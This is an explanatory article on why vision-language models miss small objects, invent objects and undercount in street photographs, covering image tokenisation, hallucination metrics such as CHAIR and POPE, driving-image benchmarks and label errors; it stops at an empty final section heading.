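# How vision-language models misread street scenes: missed small objects, invented objects and underestimated content

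## How a vision-language model reads a street scene

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Given a photograph of a street, it can describe the scene in a few sentences or answer a question about it, such as how many people are on the crossing. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini work this way when a user uploads a picture. On street scenes, VLMs miss small or distant things, describe things that are not there, and underestimate how many objects there are or how much of something is present.

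Several groups depend on these readings. Researchers in automated driving have VLMs describe the road ahead, answer questions about it and propose a manoeuvre. Public-health and planning researchers use them for street audits, which once required a person to walk each block with a checklist of pavements, kerb ramps, litter and trees. Urban statisticians have them answer the same questions about thousands of images to estimate how green or how busy each district is. Blind people use phone apps that describe what the camera points at. The most harmful error depends on the use, such as a missed cyclist for a car or an invented crossing for a blind person about to step off the kerb. In a statistician's estimates, scattered mistakes tend to cancel out, but a small undercount that recurs in every image biases the result.

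Four image sources recur in the research. nuScenes (2019) contains 1,000 twenty-second driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, recorded with six cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging). Human annotators drew three-dimensional boxes around the road users. The Waymo Open Dataset, from the robotaxi company Waymo, offers similar camera and lidar recordings from American cities. CARLA is an open-source driving simulator. Its software places every car and pedestrian, so it has exact ground truth (the labels against which researchers score an output), but its images are rendered. Google Street View has panoramas from many countries but no such labels, so audit researchers have to collect human ratings themselves. They usually download flat views, often only 640 pixels on a side. Using whole panoramas would be risky, since OpenAI lists panoramic and fisheye images among those its models handle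 poorly.

### From pixels to a sentence

Suppose a dashboard camera takes a 1,920 × 1,080 pixel photograph of a junction. Most current VLMs pass it through three parts, which Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit (2025), in *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Vision-Language Models*, call the visual encoder, the connector (also known as the projector) and the language backbone.

The visual encoder first cuts the photograph into a grid of square patches, commonly 14 or 16 pixels on a side. A 16-pixel colour patch contains 768 numbers (16 × 16 × 3). *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) explains that the encoder flattens these numbers into a list and multiplies it by a learned matrix to produce one vector per patch. A transformer, the type of network that also underlies language models, then mixes information between the vectors over many layers. At first, the vector for a patch of black rubber represents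 only how the patch looks. By the last layer, it can also represent that the rubber is part of a bus wheel. Developers usually begin with an encoder such as CLIP or SigLIP, already trained on images and captions to give matching pairs similar vectors.

The encoder is a small part of the model. *GroundAnything* (2026) combines the encoder of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, with a small language model. The encoder has about 401 million of the system's 4.8 billion parameters, and the projector has 27 million.

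A language model cannot use the encoder's vectors as they are, because they differ in length and meaning from the vectors it uses for words. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, solved this for their model LLaVA with a single matrix:

H = W · Z

Here Z is the encoder's output, W the projection matrix and H the resulting visual tokens, which have the same length as word vectors. The team first trained only W, on 595,000 pairs of images and captions, and kept the encoder and language model fixed. Later projectors are small neural networks, and many also compress the encoder's output. In Qwen3-VL, an open model family from Alibaba, the projector merges each block of 2 × 2 patches into one visual token, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). With 16-pixel patches, each token covers 32 × 32 pixels. To give the language model finer detail, Qwen3-VL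 also takes features from three depths of the encoder and adds them to the language model's first three layers, without increasing the number of tokens.

The visual tokens and the words of the user's question now form one sequence, and the language model continues it one text token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Liu and colleagues write the probability of a whole answer as a product over its tokens:

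p(answer | image, question) = ∏ p(xᵢ | image, question, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

Each new token xᵢ depends on the image, the question and everything the model has already written. After "five parked cars and a fire", the word "hydrant" is likely even if the photograph shows no hydrant. This tendency to predict words from the text alone is called the language prior.

The formula does not link the word "hydrant" to a place in the photograph. A link between a word in the output and the image region that justifies it is called grounding. Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit use the term for the ability to locate the object or region that a description or instruction refers to. The two senses are related because, if a model can point to the hydrant, a user can check that part of the image to see whether the word is justified.

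### Tiles and native resolution

Early encoders accepted images of only one small, fixed size. LLaVA-1.5, the 2023 successor to LLaVA, pads every picture to a square and shrinks it to 336 × 336 pixels. This gives 24 × 24 patches, or 576 visual tokens (*Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models*, 2026). In the junction photograph, each patch covers an 80 × 80 pixel square of the original, and over two fifths of the tokens cover only padding. Developers have since used two methods to handle larger images.

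Tiling cuts the photograph into pieces of the size the encoder accepts and encodes each piece separately. A shrunken copy of the whole photograph, the thumbnail, is encoded too, to preserve the overall layout. InternVL, an open model family from Shanghai AI Laboratory, uses tiles of 448 × 448 pixels and turns each into 256 tokens. Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, ran it with at most twelve tiles and a thumbnail, or at most 3,328 tokens. InternVL picks the grid that best fits the photograph's proportions and considers the photograph's size only to break ties. The junction photograph gets four tiles across and two down, a grid of 1,792 × 896 pixels, and a 4K version of the same view gets the same grid. Detail too fine for the grid is lost. When Zhao and colleagues raised the longer edge of their test images from 224 to 2,048 pixels, the number of tiles did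 not change for 70.2% of the questions.

Tiling can also split an object. A bus that crosses the border between two tiles reaches the encoder in two halves, and the language model has to put them together. Tiled designs often need special tokens to mark how the tiles fit together, which *LLaVA-UHD v3* (2025) avoids by encoding the image whole.

Encoding at native resolution means keeping the photograph's original size and proportions, so the number of tokens grows with the number of pixels. The Qwen models have done this since Qwen2-VL, and the image sizes that Zhao and colleagues tried produced from roughly 37 to 15,000 tokens. *VTCBench* (2025) calculates the token count for Qwen3-VL as width times height in pixels, divided by 16 × 16 × 4.

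More tokens mean more computation, so the large commercial services set limits. Their makers have not published the networks, but they do publish the rules for images:

- Anthropic's *Vision* guide gives 28 × 28 pixels per visual token. Claude 4.7 and later models accept up to 2,576 pixels on the long edge and 4,784 tokens, and the service shrinks anything larger.
- GPT-6 Astra uses patches of 32 × 32 pixels. By default it keeps the original dimensions of all but the most extreme images, and OpenAI rejects an image that needs more than 30,000 patches. The older GPT-4o used tiles: the service shrinks the shorter side to 768 pixels and counts squares of 512.
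- Google's *Media resolution* page describes a budget that the user chooses, from about 280 to 2,240 tokens per image for Gemini 3 and Gemini 4, with 1,120 as the default.

These rules give the following numbers of visual tokens for the junction photograph and for the same view from a 4K camera. The GPT-6 Astra figures are patch counts before OpenAI applies its billing multiplier.

| Model | Method | 1,920 × 1,080 | 3,840 × 2,160 |
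|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | one shrunken square | 576 | 576 |
| InternVL3.5 | tiles and thumbnail | 2,304 | 2,304 |
| Qwen3-VL | native | about 2,025 | about 8,100 |
| Claude 4.7 and later | native, up to a cap | 2,691 | 4,784 |
| GPT-6 Astra | native | 2,040 | 8,160 |
| Gemini 4 | default budget | about 1,120 | about 1,120 |

The table shows that a better camera makes no difference to some of the models. Even at native resolution, a person far down the street can fit inside the square of the image that one token covers. The table does not rank the models by accuracy, because a token in one model may carry more information than a token in another.

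### The errors on one street

Say that the junction photograph contains twelve pedestrians, five parked cars, a white bus, a traffic light and, a long way off, a cyclist. Trees fill about 30% of the picture. There is no fire hydrant. A VLM returns this description:

> A busy street has eight pedestrians, a red bus and five parked cars. A fire hydrant stands on the right-hand pavement. Trees take up about a tenth of the view.

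The user then asks whether there is a traffic light, and the model correctly answers that there is one and that it is red. When the user asks about a cyclist, the model answers that there is none.

The cyclist is a miss, an object in the image that the model fails to detect. The traffic light is an omission, an object that the model can recognise when asked but leaves out of its description. The two errors look identical in the description but need different remedies, because a better question recovers the traffic light but not the cyclist. A "yes" to the follow-up question doesn't prove that the model detected the traffic light, since most junctions have them and a model could answer from the language prior without using the picture. The model also got the colour right, which is better evidence that it used the picture.

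A hallucination is an object, attribute or relation that appears in the model's description but not in the image. The fire hydrant is a hallucinated object. The bus is real, but its redness is a hallucinated attribute. If the description had put a pedestrian on the bus steps when everyone was on the pavement, that would have been a hallucinated relation.

Underestimation means reporting a count, area or size that is systematically below the true one. Reporting eight pedestrians instead of twelve, or a tenth instead of three tenths, may be examples, but one photograph cannot show that the error is systematic. A model that reports eight people on this street and sixteen on the next, when both have twelve, is inaccurate but not biased. The cause of the error also cannot be determined from the count alone. The model may have failed to detect four distant people, or it may have detected all twelve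 and counted them incorrectly.

The makers of the strongest models of late 2026 still warn of such errors. In a guide covering models up to Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic says that object counts are approximate, especially for large numbers of small objects, and that models may hallucinate when images are low-quality, rotated or very small. OpenAI also warns of approximate counts and incorrect descriptions, and recommends using the original image size to detect small objects. Neither company gives error rates with these warnings.

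### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of reported objects that are real. Recall is the share of real objects that the model reports. Not counting trees, the photograph shows twenty objects: twelve pedestrians, five cars, a bus, a traffic light and a cyclist. The description names fifteen: eight pedestrians, five cars, a bus and a hydrant. Fourteen of these are real, and the hydrant is invented.

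Precision = 14 / 15 = 93%

Recall = 14 / 20 = 70%

The hydrant lowers precision. The cyclist, the traffic light and the four pedestrians absent from the description lower recall, which does not distinguish misses from omissions. Both figures are necessary because a model can achieve high precision by mentioning very few objects. The description "There is a bus" has a precision of 100% and a recall of 5%.

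The scores depend on what a researcher counts. Suppose the researcher counts kinds of object instead of single objects. The description names four kinds, three of which are in the photograph, and the photograph holds five, so precision falls to 75% and recall to 60%. The undercount of pedestrians no longer affects the score, because "pedestrian" counts as correct. Neither method scores the colour of the bus or the share of trees, so scoring a whole description takes further measures. Labelling errors also affect the scores. If the annotator overlooked the distant cyclist, a model that correctly reports the cyclist loses precision.

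### How an object detector differs

An object detector is a narrower tool for the same photograph. Networks such as Faster R-CNN or YOLO return a list of objects, each with a class such as "pedestrian", the coordinates of a box around it and a confidence score such as 0.91. Developers fix the list of classes before training. COCO, a widely used training dataset, has eighty classes, including fire hydrants and traffic lights but not kerb ramps. A conventional detector trained on it therefore cannot report a kerb ramp or that a bus is blocking one. A VLM can in principle do both. Some early VLMs used a detector as their visual encoder, and Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit name the predefined categories as one of the limits that led developers to prefer patches.

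The detector has a short vocabulary, but its output is easy to check and adjust. Every detected object has a box, so a count is the number of boxes. An operator can lower the score threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 to raise recall at lower precision, which may add the distant cyclist along with some false boxes. A VLM's sentence has no such threshold, and it presents "a bus" and "a fire hydrant" as equally certain.

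Some vision-language models can now also locate objects. Google's *Image understanding* page lists object detection among Gemini's uses, and Claude returns pixel coordinates on request, though Anthropic says they are approximate and refer to the resized image. Claude's high-resolution models resize the 4K photograph to a width of 2,576 pixels, so a user has to multiply the coordinates by about 1.49 to place a box on the right pedestrian in the original.

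## How invented and missing objects in a description are counted

To compute precision and recall for a written description, a researcher must decide which objects the text names, which objects the photograph contains and when a word counts as a match for an object. The rules for this differ between two widely used tests, CHAIR and POPE, so a model can do well on one and badly on the other. Both tests use COCO's everyday photographs and eighty object classes, and their results apply only partly to street scenes.

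### Word matching: CHAIR

Older caption scores measure how closely the wording resembles captions that people wrote for the same image, so a caption can score well even if it mentions an object that isn't there. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which two models captioned a photograph of a woman talking on a phone. One model's caption included a bench that was not there and scored 0.87 on CIDEr, a common wording-based score. The caption without the bench scored 0.54.

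Their alternative, CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), has one version for object mentions and one for whole captions:

CHAIRᵢ = hallucinated objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

CHAIRₛ = captions with at least one hallucinated object / all captions

Lower is better for both, and CHAIRᵢ is simply 1 minus precision.

A program counts the objects by matching words. It splits the caption into words, turns plurals into singulars and looks each word up in a list of synonyms for the COCO classes, so that "player" counts as a person. It handles compounds separately, so that "hot dog" doesn't count as a dog. The program then compares the result with a list of what the image contains, which combines COCO's object labels with the objects that people mentioned in their own captions. Rohrbach and colleagues used both sources because, with either one alone, the program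 marked correct words as hallucinations. COCO labels dining tables, for instance, but people also write "table" for a coffee table, and people's captions leave out much of what is in a picture.

The description of the junction mentions four kinds of COCO object, one of which, the fire hydrant, is invented. CHAIRᵢ is therefore 0.25, and the caption counts as hallucinated for CHAIRₛ. The omitted traffic light and the missed cyclist do not affect either score.

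Rohrbach and colleagues deliberately did not count missing objects. They reasoned that a caption is a summary and that human judges mind a false statement more than an unspecific one. They also cited research in which visually impaired people disagreed about whether they wanted captions to be correct or complete. This reasoning suits holiday photographs better than driving, where missing a cyclist is more dangerous than inventing one.

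The 2018 captions were single sentences, and 7.4% to 17.7% of them contained a hallucinated object, depending on the model. VLMs write much longer texts, which makes CHAIR harder to interpret. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) gave five early VLMs two nearly equivalent instructions, one for "a short caption" and one for "a brief description". Under the second instruction, LLaVA's average caption grew from 64 to 91 words, its CHAIRᵢ rose from 10.5% to 18.8%, and the share of its captions with a hallucination rose from 33% to 63%. LLaVA's CHAIRᵢ was lower than MultiModal-GPT's under the first instruction but higher under the second. InstructBLIP, which scored best by far, wrote fewer than nine words per caption. CHAIR scores are therefore comparable only between models that received the same instruction and wrote at similar length.

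### Yes/no questions: POPE

Li and colleagues proposed to stop parsing descriptions and to ask about objects directly. Their test, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), uses 500 COCO images with more than three labelled objects each. For every image, the model answers six questions of the form "Is there a car in the image?" Three of them name an object that is present and three name one that is absent. There are three ways of choosing the absent objects:

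- Random: any classes that the image does not contain.
- Popular: the classes that are most frequent in the whole dataset but absent from this image.
- Adversarial: the absent classes that most often occur together with the objects in this image.

For a photograph of cars at a traffic light, the random method might pick a toaster, the popular method a chair and the adversarial method a truck. InstructBLIP's accuracy was 88.7% on the random questions, 81.4% on the popular ones and 74.4% on the adversarial ones. Its recall barely changed, while its precision fell from 85% to 68%. The model recognised real objects about equally well in all three sets, but it accepted absent ones more often when they were plausible.

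POPE's main score is F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Half the objects in the questions are present, so a model that always answers "yes" has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 67%. MultiModal-GPT answered "yes" to every popular and adversarial question and had an F1 of 66.7%. LLaVA answered "yes" to more than 95% of questions and had an F1 between 67% and 69%. An F1 of 67% can therefore come from a model whose answers have nothing to do with the picture, so Li and colleagues also report the share of "yes" answers.

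The POPE paper presents its test as more stable than CHAIR. Across four phrasings of the prompt, LLaVA's F1 score on POPE had a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points, against 3.2 for CHAIRᵢ. But LLaVA is a poor choice for this comparison because it answers "yes" to almost every question, which keeps its score stable under any phrasing. A second check is more convincing, and suggests that models' answers to POPE agree well with the captions they write. InstructBLIP answered "no" for 1,303 objects, none of which appeared in its captions. MiniGPT-4 answered "no" for 1,445 objects, 5 of which appeared in its captions.

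POPE cannot detect objects that a description leaves out, because its questions name the object. Its recall measures whether a model recognises an object when asked about it. A model could answer every question about traffic lights correctly and still never mention one in a description.

Later tests used the same idea with different questions. *H-POPE* (2024) adds questions about attributes. *Towards a Systematic Evaluation of Hallucinations in Large-Vision Language Models* (Seth, Manocha and Agarwal, 2024) introduces HALLUCINOGEN, a test whose questions are worded as if an absent object were present, such as "Where is the clock in the image?" Models such as LLaVA-1.5 could answer correctly that a photograph contained no person and still describe where the person was when asked for the location. Questions about what would change if an object were removed caused even more errors than questions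 about location. Most of the eleven models tested, all from 2024 or earlier, did little better than guessing on most of these question types. People often ask questions that assume an object is there. A blind pedestrian, for example, is more likely to ask how far away the crossing is than whether there is one.

Open-ended answers are harder to score than yes-or-no answers. Seth and colleagues searched them for words such as "no", "not" and "never", but this rule would wrongly count "There is no traffic near the clock" as a denial that the clock is there. They also had GPT-4o classify the answers, and the two methods mostly agreed.

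### Measuring what a description leaves out

Suppose a street photograph contains ten objects. A long description names six of them and invents two more. A short description names three and invents none.

| Description | Real objects named | Invented objects | CHAIRᵢ | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 6 | 2 | 2/8 = 0.25 | 6/10 = 0.6 |
| Short | 3 | 0 | 0/3 = 0 | 3/10 = 0.3 |

The short description has a perfect CHAIR score of zero, although it leaves out seven objects. A developer could lower a model's CHAIR score just by training it to write less. The long description has twice the recall, but a model could reach 100% recall by listing all eighty COCO classes for every picture. The long description also has the higher F1, at 0.67 against 0.46, but only because F1 gives invented and missing objects the same weight. No formula can set the right weight, because it depends on whether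 the description is for a driver-assistance system, a statistician or a person about to cross the road.

Many researchers now report both a hallucination score and a coverage score. *Beyond Logits* (2026) reports CHAIR alongside the share of labelled objects that the captions mention. AMBER, a newer test, has its own coverage measure, Cover, which *SAGE* (2026) uses together with CHAIRᵢ. According to *Context-Aware Decoding for Faithful Vision-Language Generation* (2026), two methods intended to reduce hallucination, VCD and M3ID, raised coverage but had substantially higher hallucination rates than the paper's own method. They would have looked like the better choice if only Cover had been reported.

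The strongest models now write hundreds of words about an image, and eighty object classes are too few to score such a text. *CapProbe* (2026) therefore tests detailed captions with dense questions about the whole scene. It measures the share of questions that a caption covers and the share of covered questions that it gets right, then multiplies the two to get the overall score.

| Model | Covered | Correct where covered | Overall |
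|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.5% | 93.9% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.3% | 93.4% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 67.7% | 93.2% | 63.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.7% | 93.3% | 68.7% |

These models, released between February and June 2026, differ little in how often their statements are true but greatly in how much they state. GPT-5.5, the most accurate of the four by a small margin, leaves half the questions unanswered. The images are not specifically of streets, and an unanswered question may mean that the model left the detail out or that it failed to recognize it. Still, the pattern suggests that a hallucination score alone would capture little of the difference between recent models.

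*PerceptionRubrics* (2026) checks long captions against a separate checklist for each image. The checklists for its 1,038 images contain 10,718 items, about ten per image. Of these, 4,053 cover things that a caption must get right, and 6,665 cover details that models easily get wrong.

### Language models as judges

Word matching misses a bus when a caption calls it "the double-decker blocking the junction". Many tests therefore use a second language model, the judge, to assess the caption. The judge's instructions determine what the score means. *CycleCap* (2026) uses several such tests. In CapsBench, the judge answers yes/no questions about the image using only the caption. In MMHal, which has 96 images with difficult questions, the judge rates each answer from 0 (fully hallucinated) to 6.

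In CAPability, another of these tests, the judge receives one true label, such as "arch", and decides whether the caption mentions it. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) warns against reading the result as a hallucination rate. A "no" means that the caption omitted the arch, and the judge does not check for false statements. Using the test as a hallucination score would favour wordy models, because they mention more things.

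*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) measures both errors by having a judge list the differences between a model's caption and a human reference, then check each difference against the image. The procedure counts a statement as a hallucination only if the image shows it to be false, so a real bollard that the human left out does not count as one. Facts that only the human mentioned go into a separate count. Doubtful statements are not counted, so the hallucination figure is a cautious minimum.

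Models used as judges also make mistakes. For *HALP* (2026), three experts labelled 200 answers by hand, and GPT-4's verdict matched their consensus in 97% of cases. That agreement is high enough to separate a model that hallucinates in 40% of its answers from one that does so in 10%, but not to rank two models whose accuracies differ by half a percentage point, as several do in CapProbe. *HalDec-Bench* (2026) tests the judges themselves. One of its prompts instructs a model to rate from 0 to 100 how correctly a sentence describes an image, and the benchmark compares such ratings with human annotations.

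### BetterCheck: a test on driving images

Few studies measure invented and missing objects on the same driving images. *BetterCheck* (Mahawatta Dona, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2025) did so with 500 front-camera images from the Waymo Open Dataset, 25 from each of 20 drives covering different neighbourhoods, weather and times of day. GPT-4o, a commercial model from 2024, and two locally run models, MiniCPM-V and LLaVA, each described every image three times. The researchers asked for one short sentence per type of object, in the form "There are cars", and told the models to look carefully, "especially people".

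Human annotators then compared each sentence with the image and marked it correct or incorrect. Next, they compared the sentences with Waymo's labels for vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs to find labelled road users that the captions had left out. The last four rows of the table come from this second comparison.

| | GPT-4o | MiniCPM-V | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct sentences | 99.6% | 94.8% | 85.6% |
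| Captions without an incorrect sentence | 97.1% | 88.0% | 71.9% |
| Precision | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Recall | 78.0% | 25.6% | 56.4% |
| F1 | 87.7% | 40.7% | 72.1% |
| Matthews correlation | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.61 |

GPT-4o's recall shows that it left out 22% of the labelled road users, even though the prompt asked for them. The first row alone would make the model look nearly flawless. The test does not measure undercounting, because the prompt asked for types of object, and "There are people" is correct whether the image contains one pedestrian or twelve.

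All three models have a precision of 100% only because Mahawatta Dona and colleagues assumed it. They argued that Waymo's human annotators had worked so carefully that no model could find a road user the annotators had missed. Even if that is true, a model can still describe a pedestrian who does not exist, which should lower its precision. LLaVA most often invented fire hydrants and parking meters, which could not count against it in this comparison because they are not among the labelled road users. The share of correct sentences is a better guide to hallucination in this study than precision is.

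The recall figures conflict with the paper's text, which reports that MiniCPM-V "does not seem to miss anything" even though its recall of 25.6% is the lowest of the three models. A filter may explain the contradiction. The researchers discarded every sentence of more than 50 characters, since a long sentence can be partly right and partly wrong, and MiniCPM-V often wrote long sentences about several objects at once. If its mentions of pedestrians and cars were in the discarded sentences, the 25.6% reflects the filter more than the model's ability to detect road users. The text also reports that GPT-4o did not seem to overlook road users, which does not fit its recall of 78%.

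#### The self-check and class imbalance

The same study tested whether a model can find its own errors. Each model was given a sentence from one of its captions, along with another of its captions for the same image, and asked whether the second caption supported the sentence. This assumes that a model will repeat what is in the image but invent something different each time. Because the model does not look at the image again, the test misses any invented detail that recurs in every caption.

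GPT-4o's self-check had an F1 of 95.4% and an accuracy of 91.2%. Its Matthews correlation, however, was 0.08, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The reason is class imbalance: nearly all of GPT-4o's sentences were correct to begin with, so there was very little to find. The published percentages correspond to these proportions, scaled to 22 wrong sentences:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
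|---|---|---|
| Correct sentences | 4,630 | 434 |
| Wrong sentences | 13 | 9 |

The self-check caught 9 of the 22 wrong sentences and threw out 434 correct ones along the way, so only 2% of its rejections were justified. A check that accepted every sentence would catch nothing, yet it would have an accuracy of 99.6% and an F1 of 99.8%, better than GPT-4o on both. F1 is so forgiving because it depends mainly on the 4,630 correct sentences that the check accepted, and the 9 wrong sentences that it caught do not enter the formula at all. The Matthews correlation uses all four cells. With TP and FN for the accepted and rejected correct sentences, and FP and TN for the accepted and rejected wrong ones, it is

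MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

which gives 0.08 for the table. For the check that accepts everything, the formula gives 0 divided by 0, which researchers by convention treat as 0.

LLaVA made more mistakes. Its self-check rejected a quarter of the wrong sentences and 11% of the correct ones, for a Matthews correlation of 0.14. MiniCPM-V's result is unknown because the paper gives the same precision, recall, F1, accuracy and correlation for its self-check as for its detection of road users, which is almost certainly a copying error. Mahawatta Dona and colleagues conclude that the models can improve their captions by removing inconsistent sentences. For GPT-4o, this lowered the share of wrong sentences from 0.43% to 0.28% but also removed one in twelve correct sentences.

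### Errors in the ground truth

All of these scores treat the human labels as correct, so a model loses points when it reports something real that the annotators overlooked.

The objects that annotators miss are mostly small. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) looked for errors in Pascal VOC, an older collection of everyday photographs. Most of the errors were unlabelled objects, and wrong class names were rare. When the researchers considered only objects of at least 40 pixels, the number of errors dropped sharply. Pascal VOC is not a driving dataset, and Waymo's annotators may have been more thorough. But a distant pedestrian in a dashboard photograph is often smaller than 40 pixels, so it is risky to assume, as BetterCheck does, that the labels are complete.

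Some of POPE's official answers are wrong because of errors in COCO's annotations. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people relabel all 500 images and agree on each answer. Of the official "yes" answers, 9.3% were wrong and 13.8% were ambiguous. The wrong ones typically involved lookalikes, such as a scooter labelled as a motorcycle. Of the official "no" answers, 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% were ambiguous. In these cases, the original annotators had overlooked barely visible objects, including people in the background or behind glass.

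These errors changed the models' ranking. Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous questions and rescored 17 open models. InternVL2.5-26B fell from first place to tenth, while the larger InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second. The smaller model had answered "yes" 54% of the time, compared with 44% for the larger one. It had therefore gained points from the false "yes" labels, while the larger model had lost points for correctly answering "no".

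As models improve, label errors make up a growing share of the mistakes a benchmark records. *SpecLook* (2026) describes a system that decides whether it needs a closer look at an image before it answers. Of the answers it gave after a single view, 234 were wrong under the original POPE labels. Under the RePOPE labels, 137 of these were right and 41 were too ambiguous to score, which leaves 56 real errors, fewer than a quarter of the original number. A further gain in score on the original labels could therefore mean that a model recognizes objects better, or that its answers match more of COCO's labeling errors.

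### When people disagree

Some questions about a street have no single correct answer, however good the annotators are. In BetterCheck, agreement between annotators ranged from 50% to 80%, partly because one person accepted "truck" for a pickup and another did not. Street audits also ask whether a place is well maintained, accessible or pleasant, and people disagree more fundamentally about those questions.

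Mushkani (2025), in *Do Vision-Language Models See Urban Scenes as People Do?*, measured them. Twelve Montreal residents from seven community organisations described 100 street scenes, half of them photographs and half realistic synthetic images. They filled in 230 forms with 30 questions each, from the type of vegetation to the overall impression. Seven VLMs answered the same questions. Where only one answer was possible, the score was the share of images on which the model matched the human majority. Where several were possible, it was the Jaccard overlap between the model's set of answers A and the human set B:

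J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If residents tick trees and grass, and a model ticks trees and bushes, they share one of the three answers ticked, so J is 0.33. The best model, Claude Sonnet, averaged 0.31 over all 30 questions, and the weakest, Llama 4 Maverick, averaged 0.16.

These low scores do not mean that the models were wrong about two thirds of what they saw. To find out how far the residents agreed among themselves, Mushkani used Krippendorff's α, which compares the observed disagreement Dₒ with the disagreement Dₑ that random answers would produce:

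α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. The residents agreed most about whether people were present, seating and economic activity, and least about design, the size of the space and signs of the time of day or season. Models tended to score higher on the questions on which people agreed, but there were exceptions. Residents agreed well about economic activity, yet the models scored only moderately, which suggests that they failed to use evidence in the images. The models did well on the spatial layout of a scene although people agreed only moderately, perhaps because the models assumed typical layouts.

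The benchmark is small, and each image has only one to three forms. An answer is kept if at least half the annotators ticked it, so with one form the "majority" is one person's opinion, and with two it includes everything either person ticked. The scores are better suited to comparing questions with each other than to measuring how good a model is.

In *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Mushkani (2026) argues that benchmarks should publish the agreement between people next to every model score and report how often people and models decline to answer. In Montreal, several models chose "not applicable" for the overall impression far more often than residents did. Part of the difference arose because the prompt told models to use "not applicable" when they were uncertain,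 while residents had a separate option for "cannot judge".

Mushkani argues that letting a language model judge the answers would only hide the disagreement, because the judge would apply one fixed idea of a comfortable or safe street, which residents could no longer see or contest. This objection is strong for comfort and safety but much weaker for whether there is a bench, because people largely agree on that and the judge can be checked against their answers.

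### Right once or right every time

A model that scores 97% may always fail on the same 3% of images, or it may occasionally fail on any image. In the second case, if the errors are independent, the chance of four correct answers in a row is 0.97⁴, or 89%. For a system that has to recognise the same pedestrian in successive frames, the difference between these cases matters more than a percentage point of average accuracy.

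Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, tested how consistently 18 models from leading developers answered 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many of the coffee mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, a first question and three close variants, and each model answered every question repeatedly. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt. Their average fell to 85.8% when a family counted only if the model was consistently right across the repeats and variants. The best model reached 92.4% on this measure, and Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, identifies it as GPT-6.2 Astra.

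Perception was the main weakness. Visual questions accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped far less with them than with text. The exam probably overstates how often models fail on ordinary pictures, since Kelly and colleagues kept a first question only if at least one of five models from early 2026 had failed it in four attempts. Its images are also not street scenes. But the five top-scoring models solved every family at least once, which suggests that many of their remaining errors involve things they can recognise but do not recognise every time.

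## Why small and distant objects are missed

A vision-language model can miss the distant cyclist in the junction photograph for three reasons. The camera and any resizing may leave too few pixels, the visual encoder may discard the detail that distinguishes a cyclist from a post, or the language model may receive that detail and fail to use it. In all three cases the model answers "no" when asked whether there is a cyclist, but a sharper camera helps only if the image had too few pixels.

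### How many pixels and tokens a person covers

The height h of an object in a photograph depends on the camera's focal length f (in pixels), the object's real height H and its distance Z:

h = f × H / Z

The front camera in nuScenes records images of 1,600 × 900 pixels and has a focal length of about 1,266 pixels. A person 1.7 metres tall therefore appears about 215 pixels tall at 10 metres and 43 pixels tall at 50 metres. The width shrinks in the same proportion, so the person takes up one twenty-fifth as many pixels at 50 metres as at 10. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers those 50 metres in 3.6 seconds.

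If a model shrinks the photograph to a width of 448 pixels, the person's height falls from 43 pixels to 12, less than the height of one 14-pixel patch. A person half a metre wide then fills about a fifth of the patch. The rest of the patch shows road or buildings, and the encoder starts from a single vector for the whole patch.

Tiling restores most of the lost detail. InternVL uses the same grid of eight tiles as for the junction photograph, so the person 50 metres away is again 43 pixels, or three patches, tall. The projector then merges each block of 2 × 2 patches into one token, which leaves the person one and a half tokens tall and half a token wide.

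| Distance | Pixels in the original | Pixels at 448 wide | Patches at 448 wide | Patches with tiling | Tokens with tiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 430 | 121 | 8.6 | 30.6 | 15.3 |
| 10 m | 215 | 60 | 4.3 | 15.3 | 7.7 |
| 20 m | 108 | 30 | 2.2 | 7.7 | 3.8 |
| 30 m | 72 | 20 | 1.4 | 5.1 | 2.6 |
| 40 m | 54 | 15 | 1.1 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| 50 m | 43 | 12 | 0.9 | 3.1 | 1.5 |

Merging compresses the four vectors instead of deleting three of them, so the person may survive the step, but in less space.

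Models that work at native resolution get similar numbers. The person at 50 metres is 1.3 tokens tall for Qwen3-VL and GPT-6 Astra, and 1.5 for Claude 4.7 and later. With a 4K camera covering the same view, the height rises to 3.2 tokens for Qwen3-VL and GPT-6 Astra and 2.5 for Claude. For InternVL it stays at 1.5 because the grid of tiles does not change.

### Whether size causes the errors

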